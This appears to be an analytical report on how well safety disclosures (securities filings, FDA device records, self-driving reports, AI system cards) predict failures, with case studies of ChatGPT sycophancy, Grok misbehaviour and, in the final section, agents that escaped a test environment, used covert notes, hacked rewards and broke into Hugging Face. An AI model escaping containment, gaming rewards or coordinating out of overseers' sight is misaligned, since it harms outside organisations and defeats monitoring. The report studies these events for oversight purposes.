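| General language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The researchers checked their search by reading every relevant filing in full for 40 of the incidents they had classed as undisclosed. They found no disclosures that the search had missed.

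The study tests whether companies report incidents afterwards, not whether their filings warned of them beforehand. Its search begins on the date of the incident, and it did not check whether the general language appeared in earlier filings. The 278 should therefore not be counted as successful warnings or used to give securities filings a sensitivity of 91%.

Even if all of the general language came before the failures, it would still be a poor warning. Only 84 of the 278 passages named both the kind of technology and the kind of harm involved, and most covered only one of the two. A company could mention chatbots in one place and discrimination in another without ever connecting them.

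Such language is also common among companies with no known incident. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), an analysis of more than 30,000 annual filings from over 7,000 companies, found that the share mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Many of the passages were generic. Thousands of companies gave the warning and only 21 were in the matched sample of incidents, so nearly every warning was a false alarm, judging by the public record.

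Companies can report few specific incidents without breaking the law, because securities filings have a materiality threshold. Broadly, a company has to disclose an event if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, given its likelihood and size. An error that harms a user may be financially trivial to Alphabet. Most of the incidents that crossed the threshold involved a stated financial cost or a court case. Zillow, a property company, reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that bought homes based on an algorithm's output. General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car company.

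The sample also included 70 incidents of misinformation or harmful content and 57 errors by generative AI, the kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to a chatbot. Chincholikar and Chawla found no specific disclosure of any of them, and no disclosure of a legal consequence. Companies disclosed two of the 42 severe incidents and four of the 215 minor ones, so severity might affect disclosure, but with so few disclosures the study could have detected only a very large effect.

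### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medical devices are a better test because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps the records that AI researchers lack. It lists the AI-enabled devices it has authorised, publishes a summary of the evidence for most of them when it authorises them, and keeps a database of recalls. Researchers can therefore compare what a manufacturer disclosed with what happened later, including for devices that caused no trouble. Most of these devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, which does not require a new trial on patients.

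Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices to the recall database. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, for a total of 182 recalls. The most common reason was an error in diagnosis or measurement, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. Some devices had no reported clinical validation, meaning a test on data from real patients, whether from old records or a new trial. These devices had 2.8 times the odds of recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for the type of manufacturer, the year and the medical specialty.

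The government has not endorsed these numbers. A spokesperson for the health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm them.

A later study found the same pattern, but less firmly. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024, by which time manufacturers had recalled 43. Their published counts are detailed enough to work out how well several possible warning signs would have done:

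| Warning sign | Devices with the sign | Of these, recalled | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clinical study reported | 398 | 30 | 70% | 43% | 7.5% |
| Product combines software with hardware | 239 | 29 | 67% | 24% | 12% |
| Problem report or safety notice after authorisation | 77 | 21 | 49% | 7% | 27% |

Missing clinical evidence is a real but weak warning sign of a recall. Clinical evidence was missing for 30 of the 43 recalled devices, but also for 368 of the 860 devices that were not recalled. The odds of recall were about 1:12 for devices without it, compared with 1:20 for all devices. A regulator might reasonably use this information to decide which devices to inspect first, but could hardly ban 398 products to prevent 30 recalls.

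Whether a device includes hardware, a fact any registry entry would contain, predicted recalls better than the clinical evidence did. It caught nearly as many recalls with far fewer false alarms, probably because hardware has more ways to break. Basic facts about a product can therefore help indicate its risk, even if they don't show how well the manufacturer tested it.

Reports made after authorisation appear to predict recalls best, but the comparison is biased in their favour. Ren and colleagues collected the reports and the recalls up to the same date, so some reports may have come after the recall. The reports include safety notices, in which manufacturers announce corrective action, and a few of these may refer to the recall itself.

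When Ren and colleagues adjusted for everything else they had measured, the link with clinical evidence weakened. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had 1.39 times the recall rate of devices with a study, with a 95% interval of 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no difference. Their method shrinks weak associations towards zero. It also adjusts for later problem reports, which may be a mistake for this purpose. If poor testing leads to faults, which lead to problem reports and then to recalls, holding the reports constant hides part of the effect of poor testing. The true difference in recall rates is probably smaller than the raw threefold difference and larger than the adjusted one.

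Other confounders are harder to deal with. In Lee and colleagues' data, publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices and accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch early. But a large company may also sell more units and employ more people to look for faults, so its higher recall rate may partly reflect better detection. Manufacturers also decide whether to recall a device, so a device with a fault that nobody finds or admits is recorded as a success.

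Stricter testing can appear to increase failures when it is applied to riskier products. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) covers devices of all kinds from 2008 to 2017. The probability of a recall within nine years was 32% for devices that had gone through the FDA's stricter approval process and 13% for those that had gone through 510(k). The FDA reserves the stricter process for devices that could do the most harm. Comparisons of AI developers can mislead in the same way, since the longest system cards tend to accompany the most capable models, which may have more incidents for reasons unrelated to the quality of the card.

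"Clinical study reported" is also a very coarse measure. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, the source of Ren and colleagues' device data, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) found that only four of the 13 recalled devices with a reported study had any details of the study's design. A measure that reflected the quality of the evidence might predict failures better.

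### Disengagement reports for self-driving cars

For about a decade, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements, which are similar to near misses. A disengagement occurred when the car's software detected a failure and switched off, or when the test driver had to take over for safety. Each year, companies had to send the state's Department of Motor Vehicles a list of these events and their causes, along with the miles they had driven. It seems reasonable to expect that a car will eventually crash if its driver often has to take over.

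Researchers have matched companies' disengagement reports to crash reports, and the results are not encouraging. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) identified 41 disengagements connected with crashes between 2015 and 2019. None resulted from a fault in the car's perception, hardware or software, and some did not appear in the companies' disengagement reports. *Divergent Effects of Factors on Crashes under Autonomous and Conventional Driving Modes* (2021) matched the two sets of reports by date, manufacturer and vehicle type, and found a disengagement in about 35% of crashes in autonomous mode.

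The disengagements in that 35% were part of the same events as the crashes, as when a driver grabs the wheel just before an impact, so they gave regulators no advance warning. Testing whether disengagements predict crashes would require comparing each company's disengagement rate in one year with its crashes per mile in the next, which neither study does.

Such a comparison would have several confounders. The most obvious is the amount of driving, since earlier work described in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) found a strong correlation between autonomous miles and accidents. Location is another confounder. Cruise was involved in 21 of the 27 crashes that companies reported in California during one period in 2017, according to Consumer Watchdog, and in September and October of that year it reported more crashes than disengagements. But it did nearly all of its driving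 in San Francisco, where traffic is much harder to handle than on a quiet suburban road.

The worst problem may be that disengagement counts depend on how cautious the test driver is. A nervous driver who takes over at the first sign of trouble records more disengagements than a relaxed one, and may well prevent more crashes. The causes that companies reported could have helped to tell the two kinds of driver apart, but the DMV required no standard terms for them, and *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* notes that many entries were too repetitive and lacking in detail to reconstruct what had happened. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) adds that the data probably miss failures that went undetected and did not end in a crash.

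According to The Robot Report, Cruise and Waymo both called the disengagement reports misleading, but Cruise still publicized its own results. It announced an average of one disengagement per 28,520 miles for 2020. Its rate for 2022 was lower, with nine disengagements in more than 863,000 miles.

On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then started again and dragged the person 20 feet. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the part that showed the dragging.

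This crash shows where the reports fell short, though one crash can't establish that a measure has no predictive value. The reports covered cars under a testing permit but not those that had moved on to a deployment permit. Even the test cars often had no driver on board to take over. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles* (2024), driverless cars covered 3.3 million of the 9.1 million test miles in the year to November 2023.

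Other information had given some warning. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) recounts that in August 2023 Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews and froze at junctions, and that one collided with a fire engine. In response, the DMV had the company halve its fleet, weeks before the pedestrian was hurt. Nobody had foreseen the dragging itself. Companies did not have to report stalled cars, so the DMV knew of them only from social media and the news.

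California abolished disengagement reports in April 2026. The state's DMV explained in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies had lobbied for the change, which is a reason for some suspicion, but the research gives the department's claim a fair amount of support.

Companies must now report takeovers that follow an actual system failure, cars that stop in traffic and need a person to move them, and total miles driven, for both test and deployed cars. For test cars, they must also report hard braking, defined as a deceleration of more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on faster roads, with a minimum loss of speed. A sensor can detect this, so nobody has to judge whether the company was at fault. An AI equivalent might count the times an agent tried to use a permission it did not have, which a computer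 can log, rather than the times its developer felt concerned.

### What a model-by-model study would need

Matching disclosures to failures can produce all the measures that a regulator wants, but only if the records connect. For AI models, a researcher would need:

- every release in the period, by exact version, including the ones that caused no trouble
- each disclosure as it stood on the day of release, with dated copies of later revisions
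- incidents tied to a version, which somebody has collected in the same way for every developer
- the amount of use, such as conversations or agent tasks, to play the part of miles driven
- the dates on which the developer changed the model or its safeguards, to allow for warnings that led to a repair

To avoid hindsight bias, the people who judge the disclosures should also not know which models later failed.

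Outsiders can assemble the first two items for the leading developers with some effort, but the third is the main obstacle. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reports that the United States had no central database of AI incidents, although it has long had official records for aviation and medical devices. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, proposes compulsory reporting to an independent body, which would reduce the dependence on journalists. The EU's AI Office may be best placed to try such a study because it is entitled to receive both the safety reports and the serious-incident reports for the same models.

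Even with perfect records, a study might have too few failures to work with. To estimate a sensitivity of about 80% to within ten percentage points either way, a researcher needs roughly 62 failures. If 2% of releases fail seriously, finding that many would take about 3,100 releases, far more than the leading developers produce in a year. If 20% of releases show some minor misbehaviour, it would take about 310. The method could therefore work for frequent, minor misbehaviour within a few years, but regulators will have to rely on other evidence for rare, serious failures.

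## Chatbots that misbehaved after release

The records are too sparse to match AI disclosures to failures across many cases, but some individual failures are well documented, mostly because the companies responsible published explanations. Three of the best documented are an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, a series of scandals involving xAI's Grok chatbot on the social network X, and ChatGPT's handling of long conversations with people in distress. For each, a regulator would want to know who knew what beforehand, whether that information was in a published or filed document, and whether it would have changed a decision. The companies wrote many of the primary accounts themselves, so those accounts probably understate what the companies knew.

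### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT that made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI edited the system prompt that night to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

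OpenAI trains updates to GPT‑4o partly through reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's responses. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. People often like responses that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

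Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, including tests of its behaviour. The safety tests that could block a launch mainly concerned malicious users. A small number of ChatGPT users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before release felt its behaviour was "slightly off", but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI released the model because the users who tried it had responded well.

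The trial could hardly have revealed the fault, because it measured users' approval, which OpenAI had trained the model to win. A better model and a more flattering one would both have done well, so the good result was almost no evidence of which one OpenAI had made.

Very little of this was public. OpenAI writes system cards for major launches, but it expected this update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it prominently. It later admitted that its release notes had contained too little information. The most relevant public document was OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), published the previous August. It records that some early users seemed to be forming a bond with the model, with remarks such as "This is our last day together", and calls for research over longer periods. A reader could have learned from it that people might become attached to GPT-4o, but not that an update eight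 months later would make the model flatter its users.

A regulator with access to all of OpenAI's evidence might well have made the same decision, since the only bad news was a vague complaint among many good results. It would have been more useful to know that OpenAI had added a new reward signal and had not tested for sycophancy. Together, those facts would have justified the small step of asking for a sycophancy test before release. At least one such test already existed. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gives results for a test that Anthropic had developed by 2023, in which a user suggests a wrong answer and the tester checks whether the model goes along with it. That test might still have missed empty praise, which doesn't involve a wrong answer.

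The Californian and European rules on modified models took effect later. They might not have helped anyway, because OpenAI thought the update was minor and neither set of rules is mainly about flattery.

### Grok's changing instructions

Several of Grok's failures began with a change to its system prompt. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) lists the main ones. In February 2025, users discovered an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed an employee, and the company removed the instruction.

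In May, Grok began to answer questions about baseball and taxes with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that somebody had modified the prompt without authorisation, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that this person had bypassed the company's review process. A regulator could not have foreseen this from any description of the trained model, because only the prompt had changed. A description of who could edit the prompt and who checked the edits might have helped. The February incident, which was public, had already suggested that these controls were weak.

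xAI then promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to prevent edits without review, and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It did not clear up everything. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had not clarified whether the same edit had led Grok to question the Holocaust death toll.

A change to Grok's published prompt soon seemed to give warning of misbehaviour. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI added an instruction that Grok should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The Verge, a technology news site, reported the change on 7 July, and the next day Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler.

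xAI's explanation complicates this. In a statement that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes, the company said that a code update late on 7 July had accidentally brought back some old instructions. Its staff ran experiments to find the lines responsible. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and a third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. Grok therefore echoed extremist posts in the threads where it replied. The faulty version ran for 16 hours. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted that these were different instructions from the ones that had attracted attention in the published prompt. If xAI's account is correct, the public had been warned about the wrong lines.

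That account may also be incomplete. Willison passes on an objection from Ian Bicking, another developer, that a small change to the prompt would not push other companies' models into Nazism. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reports that Musk wrote on 12 July that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Most likely, the prompt triggered the outburst and the model was unusually easy to trigger. A developer can test how easily a model is triggered before release by giving it a range of provocative system prompts and counting how often it produces hate speech.

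Grok 3 wrote the July posts. Its successor, Grok 4, came out the next day without a system card (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Grok 4's ability to search the web soon caused new problems. When users asked for its surname, it searched for one and found a viral meme about "MechaHitler", a name Grok had given itself in the July posts. When users asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation of both faults, which the company tried to correct by editing the prompt again.

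In the Grok 4 model card, last updated on 20 August, xAI describes explicit instructions in the system prompt as its primary safeguard against deception, manipulation and similar tendencies. It also puts its basic policy on refusing harmful requests there. Many of the test results therefore describe the model with a particular prompt, and an employee can make them obsolete by editing a few sentences of that prompt. The card links to xAI's published prompts, which is more than most companies do, but outsiders also need to see changes promptly. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical essay, xAI published some instructions against misuse only after it had apparently added them to the prompt in late August.

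Microsoft's *Grok 4*, an undated catalogue entry for customers, reports that the company's own tests found the model "less aligned" than others it offered, with a higher risk of harmful content. The entry came too late to help anticipate the July posts, since it concerns the next model. But it compares the model with others, which is more informative than a developer's description of its own model alone.

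### Grok's image edits

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask Grok to alter photographs of real people. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports that users had it undress children and put them in sexualised positions. She puts the number of child sexual abuse images at no fewer than 23,000. Because Grok was part of X, the images also spread there.

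xAI had published a model card shortly before. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), dated 17 November, the company reports that the model answered 5% to 7% of several thousand harmful requests. Each request was a single message, and the card contains no test of image editing. xAI mentions a filter against requests for child sexual abuse material but gives error rates only for the filtering of questions about biology and chemistry. A careful regulator could have noticed both gaps. To see why they mattered, however, the regulator would also have needed to know about the photo-editing feature, which the card does not mention.

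The most alarming change in the card was the rise in the sycophancy rate, from 7% for Grok 4 to 19% or 23%, depending on the version of Grok 4.1. A regulator might reasonably have investigated that and still missed the image edits. xAI also disclosed that it had mistakenly run the refusal tests in earlier cards only in English. The Grok 4 card had described tests in six languages, so for three months its readers relied on a multilingual result that xAI did not have.

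xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) is dated 31 December, when the edits were already spreading. In it, xAI discusses loss of control, hacking and tests for deception, and adds that it is still working on tests that resemble real use more closely.

A filing about the product could have been far more useful than either document. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, X must assess the risks of a new function that has a critical impact on its risk profile and send the European Commission a report before deploying it. Law Society of Ireland's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* lists this duty among those that the Commission is investigating. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced the investigation on 26 January, which covers whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks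 of adding Grok's functions. An honest description of the feature would probably have been enough to change a decision, because an official who read that anyone could upload a stranger's photograph and request changes to it would have asked what happened when someone requested that the clothes be removed.

SpaceX gave investors a more specific disclosure, but only after the harm. It put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in the document it filed before its stock-market listing, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Clubic also reports that a Wired investigation found dozens of sexual deepfakes still on Grok's website in June 2026, although xAI had announced restrictions in January.

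### Long conversations with people in distress

On 26 August 2025, OpenAI disclosed in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation went on. ChatGPT might correctly refer a user to a suicide hotline at first, but many messages later give an answer that its safety training was meant to prevent. Its filters also sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* (Edwards, 2025) reports that the post followed news of a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April after extensive conversations with ChatGPT. The lawsuit's account of ChatGPT's role is an allegation.

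OpenAI wrote that it had "learned over time" about this weakness but gave no date, so outsiders cannot tell how much warning it had. The only public hints were the 2024 system card's call for research over longer periods and OpenAI's admission in May 2025 that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. Neither document mentioned that safeguards weakened.

The design of the tests helps to explain how a model could pass them and still fail in use. OpenAI's standard tests graded only the final response in a conversation that the testers had fixed in advance. The model's own earlier answers could not lead the conversation anywhere, as they do in real use. Length is a problem even for a model that never gets worse. Suppose that each response has a 99.9% chance of being acceptable, independently of the others. The chance of at least one unacceptable response in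 a conversation with 200 of them is then

$$1 - 0.999^{200} \approx 18\%$$

The figures are invented, but a system card that reported 99.9% would look reassuring. Any weakening over time would make the true risk higher.

In October 2025, OpenAI introduced a mental health test, which covers conversations with people who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and a test for emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives results for the 15 August version of GPT-5, which the company had released before these tests existed. Its responses were acceptable 27% of the time on the mental health test and 51% on the emotional reliance test, compared with 81% and 87% on the two older self-harm tests. An updated version scored 93% and 98% on the new tests.

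These results suggest that the model was weakest where OpenAI had not been testing, but they exaggerate the weakness. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so those models were likely to score low. The tests were also unstable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 System Card* reports a score of 69% for emotional reliance for the same August model, which had earlier scored 51%.

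OpenAI published estimates of how many users were at risk in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025):

| Possible sign in conversations | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

OpenAI had reported 500 million weekly users in the spring, and 0.15% of that is 750,000 people. The table counts people who may be in difficulty, some of whom will have received good answers. OpenAI reported that its update had reduced undesired responses in these conversations by 65% to 80%, but didn't give the rate before or after. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 0.1% to 0.035%, and a regulator would treat those very differently. Clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of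 the time about whether a response was acceptable.

OpenAI reported reliability of over 95% on a new set of difficult long conversations. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) later reported that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50%. A score of 95% cannot rise by half, so OpenAI must have used a harder test or a different measure. The May update also lets ChatGPT keep short notes about serious risks between conversations, because a request that looks harmless on its own may not be, given what the user wrote the day before.

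If a regulator had known early in 2025 that safeguards weakened during long conversations, it could have asked for test results at different conversation lengths, or for extra protection for teenagers. Both would cost much less than withdrawing the product. In its August post, OpenAI promised parental controls and stronger safeguards for long conversations.

| Failure | Most useful information beforehand | Who had it | In a public or filed document? | Would it have changed a decision? |
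|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's flattery | New reward signal, testers' doubts, no sycophancy test | OpenAI | No | Perhaps, by prompting a further test |
| Grok's posts, May and July 2025 | Weak control over edits to the prompt | xAI; the public in part, from February | The July prompt was public, but xAI blamed other lines | Probably, by prompting tighter controls |
| Grok's image edits | The feature itself, with no published test of it | xAI and X | Not in the model card; the EU is investigating whether X filed the risk report it owed | Very likely |
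| Long conversations | Safeguards weakened with length | OpenAI, from an unknown date | Not until August 2025 | Probably, by prompting longer tests |

### The same signs at other releases

Anyone who looks hard enough after a failure will find a warning sign, and hindsight bias will make it look stronger than it was. The only way to address this problem is to look for the same signs in releases that did not lead to a similar failure. Several of the signs are common in those releases too.

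OpenAI says it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, while its release process had no test for sycophancy. It describes withdrawing only the April update. A regulator who treated the missing test as a warning sign would have been right about one time in five, although earlier updates may also have been too flattering without anyone measuring it.

Warmth towards users was even less distinctive. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) compared GPT-4o with models from Google, Anthropic and Mistral. All four behaved similarly, and each validated the user in more than half of its messages. A regulator who treated frequent validation as a warning sign in early 2025 would have flagged all four.

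A fall in a safety score looks like a more precise sign, but it happens all the time. The GPT-5.1 card and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* together cover four successive releases of ChatGPT's faster models, and at least one score got worse each time:

| New release | A test on which it did worse | Acceptable responses, previous release | Acceptable responses, new release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Mental health | 94% | 88% |
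| GPT-5.2 Instant | Hate | 92% | 85% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | Self-harm | 94% | 88% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | Hate | 90% | 83% |

A rule that flagged every release with a lower score would have flagged all four, so a regulator could not have used it to decide which one to worry about. With a dozen tests per card, some scores will fall by chance. The GPT-5.3 case is the most informative because OpenAI checked what happened in use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports no increase in undesirable self-harm responses when the company tried the model on real users, so on the evidence available at release, the lower score was a false alarm. OpenAI promised to investigate the difference between the test result and real use.

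Companies edit system prompts too often for an edit alone to be a warning sign. xAI used edits to correct Grok, and OpenAI used one to reduce ChatGPT's flattery. A regulator would have to read each edit, and preferably test it, to judge whether it might cause misbehaviour.

The objection is weakest against the more specific signs. Few releases combine a new reward for pleasing users with no test for flattery, and few add a tool for altering strangers' photographs without publishing a test of it. The doubts of OpenAI's expert testers are harder to judge. The testers were right in April 2025, but the post-mortem doesn't include how often testers had doubted updates that caused no trouble. A developer could find this out with little effort by recording every tester's verdict before launch and comparing it with what happened afterwards.

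### What has changed in system cards

After the April failure, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and to explain known limitations even for small updates. Since October 2025 its standard tests have also covered emotional reliance and mental health emergencies.

The larger improvement came with GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, when OpenAI began to test with simulated users who respond to what the model writes, and to grade every response instead of only the last. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* includes the same kind of test. Scores still count acceptable responses rather than whole conversations, so a model can score high even if risk builds up over a very long exchange.

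xAI has moved more slowly. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), published in April, about ten weeks after the Commission opened its investigation, the company was still reusing the refusal test from the Grok 4 card, with one message per request. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* has separate sections on child safety, mental health and sycophancy.

Cards still tend to describe the model more fully than the product. OpenAI ran the tests in the GPT-5.5 Instant card without the safeguards used in ChatGPT. The results show whether the model is safe on its own, which is useful if a filter fails. But they don't show how well the filters work, or what happens when someone later changes the system prompt or adds a feature.

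## Agents that exceeded their limits in testing and internal use

Most chatbot failures become public because users see them. But an agent can misbehave inside the company that built it, during training or a test, long before there is a product or a system card. The evidence is then in the developer's logs, and outsiders depend on the developer to search them and publish the results. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this in the second half of 2026, after agents under test had broken into other organisations' systems.

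### Warnings before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The testing took place in a closed environment with some safeguards switched off. Agents found a way onto the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. They were trying to get passing scores on the benchmark.

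The timeline in OpenAI's technical report on the incident begins almost three months earlier. Many of the signals involve an internal service that supplied agents with software. Agents began using it to leave notes for one another, which OpenAI had not intended.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Days before the break-in | OpenAI's reported response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent saved a file of its own on the service, the first known case | 82 | None |
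| 8 May | An agent in training tried and failed to get onto the internet, because its task depended on online files | 64 | None |
| 12–13 May | Agents in training left requests for missing files, and one searched Hugging Face with a credential that somebody had exposed online | About 60 | None |
| 26 May | Agents got onto the internet through the service; around this time, an internal team noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access | 46 | None |
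| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run | 14 | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | The service crashed under heavy use by agents, and staff found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it | 6–7 | Took the service offline, made repairs and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |

OpenAI does not mention anyone noticing the first three signals when they occurred. From late May, different people noticed different parts of the problem. One team saw the notes in May. The staff who handled the June alert also learned of the notes, but let the run continue. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not see the significance of the notes in early July.

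Six weeks' notice would have been enough to take a simple precaution, such as closing the route to the internet or pausing the cyber tests. It is less certain that an outside official would have taken one, since the on-call staff knew more on 27 June than most regulators ever would and chose to carry on. OpenAI does not disclose how many similar alerts its staff had investigated that spring and found harmless. Their decision was reasonable if there were hundreds, because such an alert would then rarely have signalled a real problem, but it was a serious mistake if there were only two or three. OpenAI concedes only that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

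The May observation and the June alert each had a fairly innocent explanation on their own, as a curiosity of training or a noisy test. Someone who saw both would have known that the same behaviour had appeared in separate workloads a month apart, and that agents had already used it to get online.

OpenAI was also slow to recognise the break-in. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July, after an alert the day before. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out before they act. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but OpenAI improved its detection methods after learning what to look for, and it doesn't give a false alarm rate. The rate matters because staff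 must now pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

### What the training logs contained

The incident suggests that the lack of training logs in routine filings is a serious gap. OpenAI reviewed the chains of thought from past training and test runs, including those of the internal-only model that carried out most of the attack. It found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one of those runs, the model had also probed parts of the computer system outside its task increasingly often.

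Some of this conduct had earned rewards, which made similar conduct more likely. One agent had to make a social-media post show a particular time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent took control of parts of the computer it had no reason to touch, changed the time and received a reward. Another agent had to recreate some software without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original, copied it and was also rewarded.

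The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant through training, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data that agents should not have shared, rose sharply. A regulator who received only a monthly total of unauthorised messages would have missed this increase. To see it, the regulator would have needed separate counts for harmless notes and for more serious messages, such as requests for answers.

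These findings show that a sign existed, but not how often the same sign appears without an incident. OpenAI published training trends for the model that later attacked Hugging Face, but not for models that caused no incident. It does mention that agents learned to use improvised channels in rare cases during the training of "some OpenAI models", so at least that sign was not unique to the model that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI also describes reward hacking as present in all current leading models. A filing that disclosed only that some reward hacking occurred in training would therefore give a regulator almost no useful information. The direction of the trend, the severity of the conduct and whether it earned rewards could all be more useful, but finding out would require comparing them across many training runs.

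OpenAI already holds the data for such a comparison. It could run the same review on the training of every model from the past two years, using reviewers who did not know which models later misbehaved.

### Impossible tasks and missing safeguards

Part of the explanation lies in the test. ExploitGym contains 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them (22%). Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes came from this unsolved set. A task in the set was therefore far more likely to come up than one that some model had solved:

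$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47 \text{ times}$$

The agents also took part in the exchange of notes more often when OpenAI allowed them to reason for longer. Hard tasks take longer, so the effect of reasoning time is difficult to separate from that of task difficulty. When a task has no permitted solution, an agent that rarely gives up has little left to try except actions it should not take. The share of tasks that no model has solved is easy to calculate and reveals no trade secrets, and here it would have shown where to look for misbehaviour.

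The agents also influenced one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the main week of the incident. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, carried out the investigation with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. About 1,200 of them used the main collection of notes, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. If there were at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6% used the notes.

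According to Redwood Research's edition of the report, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in, although they recognised that it was outside the scope of their task. A propensity test that observes each agent alone might correctly find that few agents start an attack, but it would not show how many would join one.

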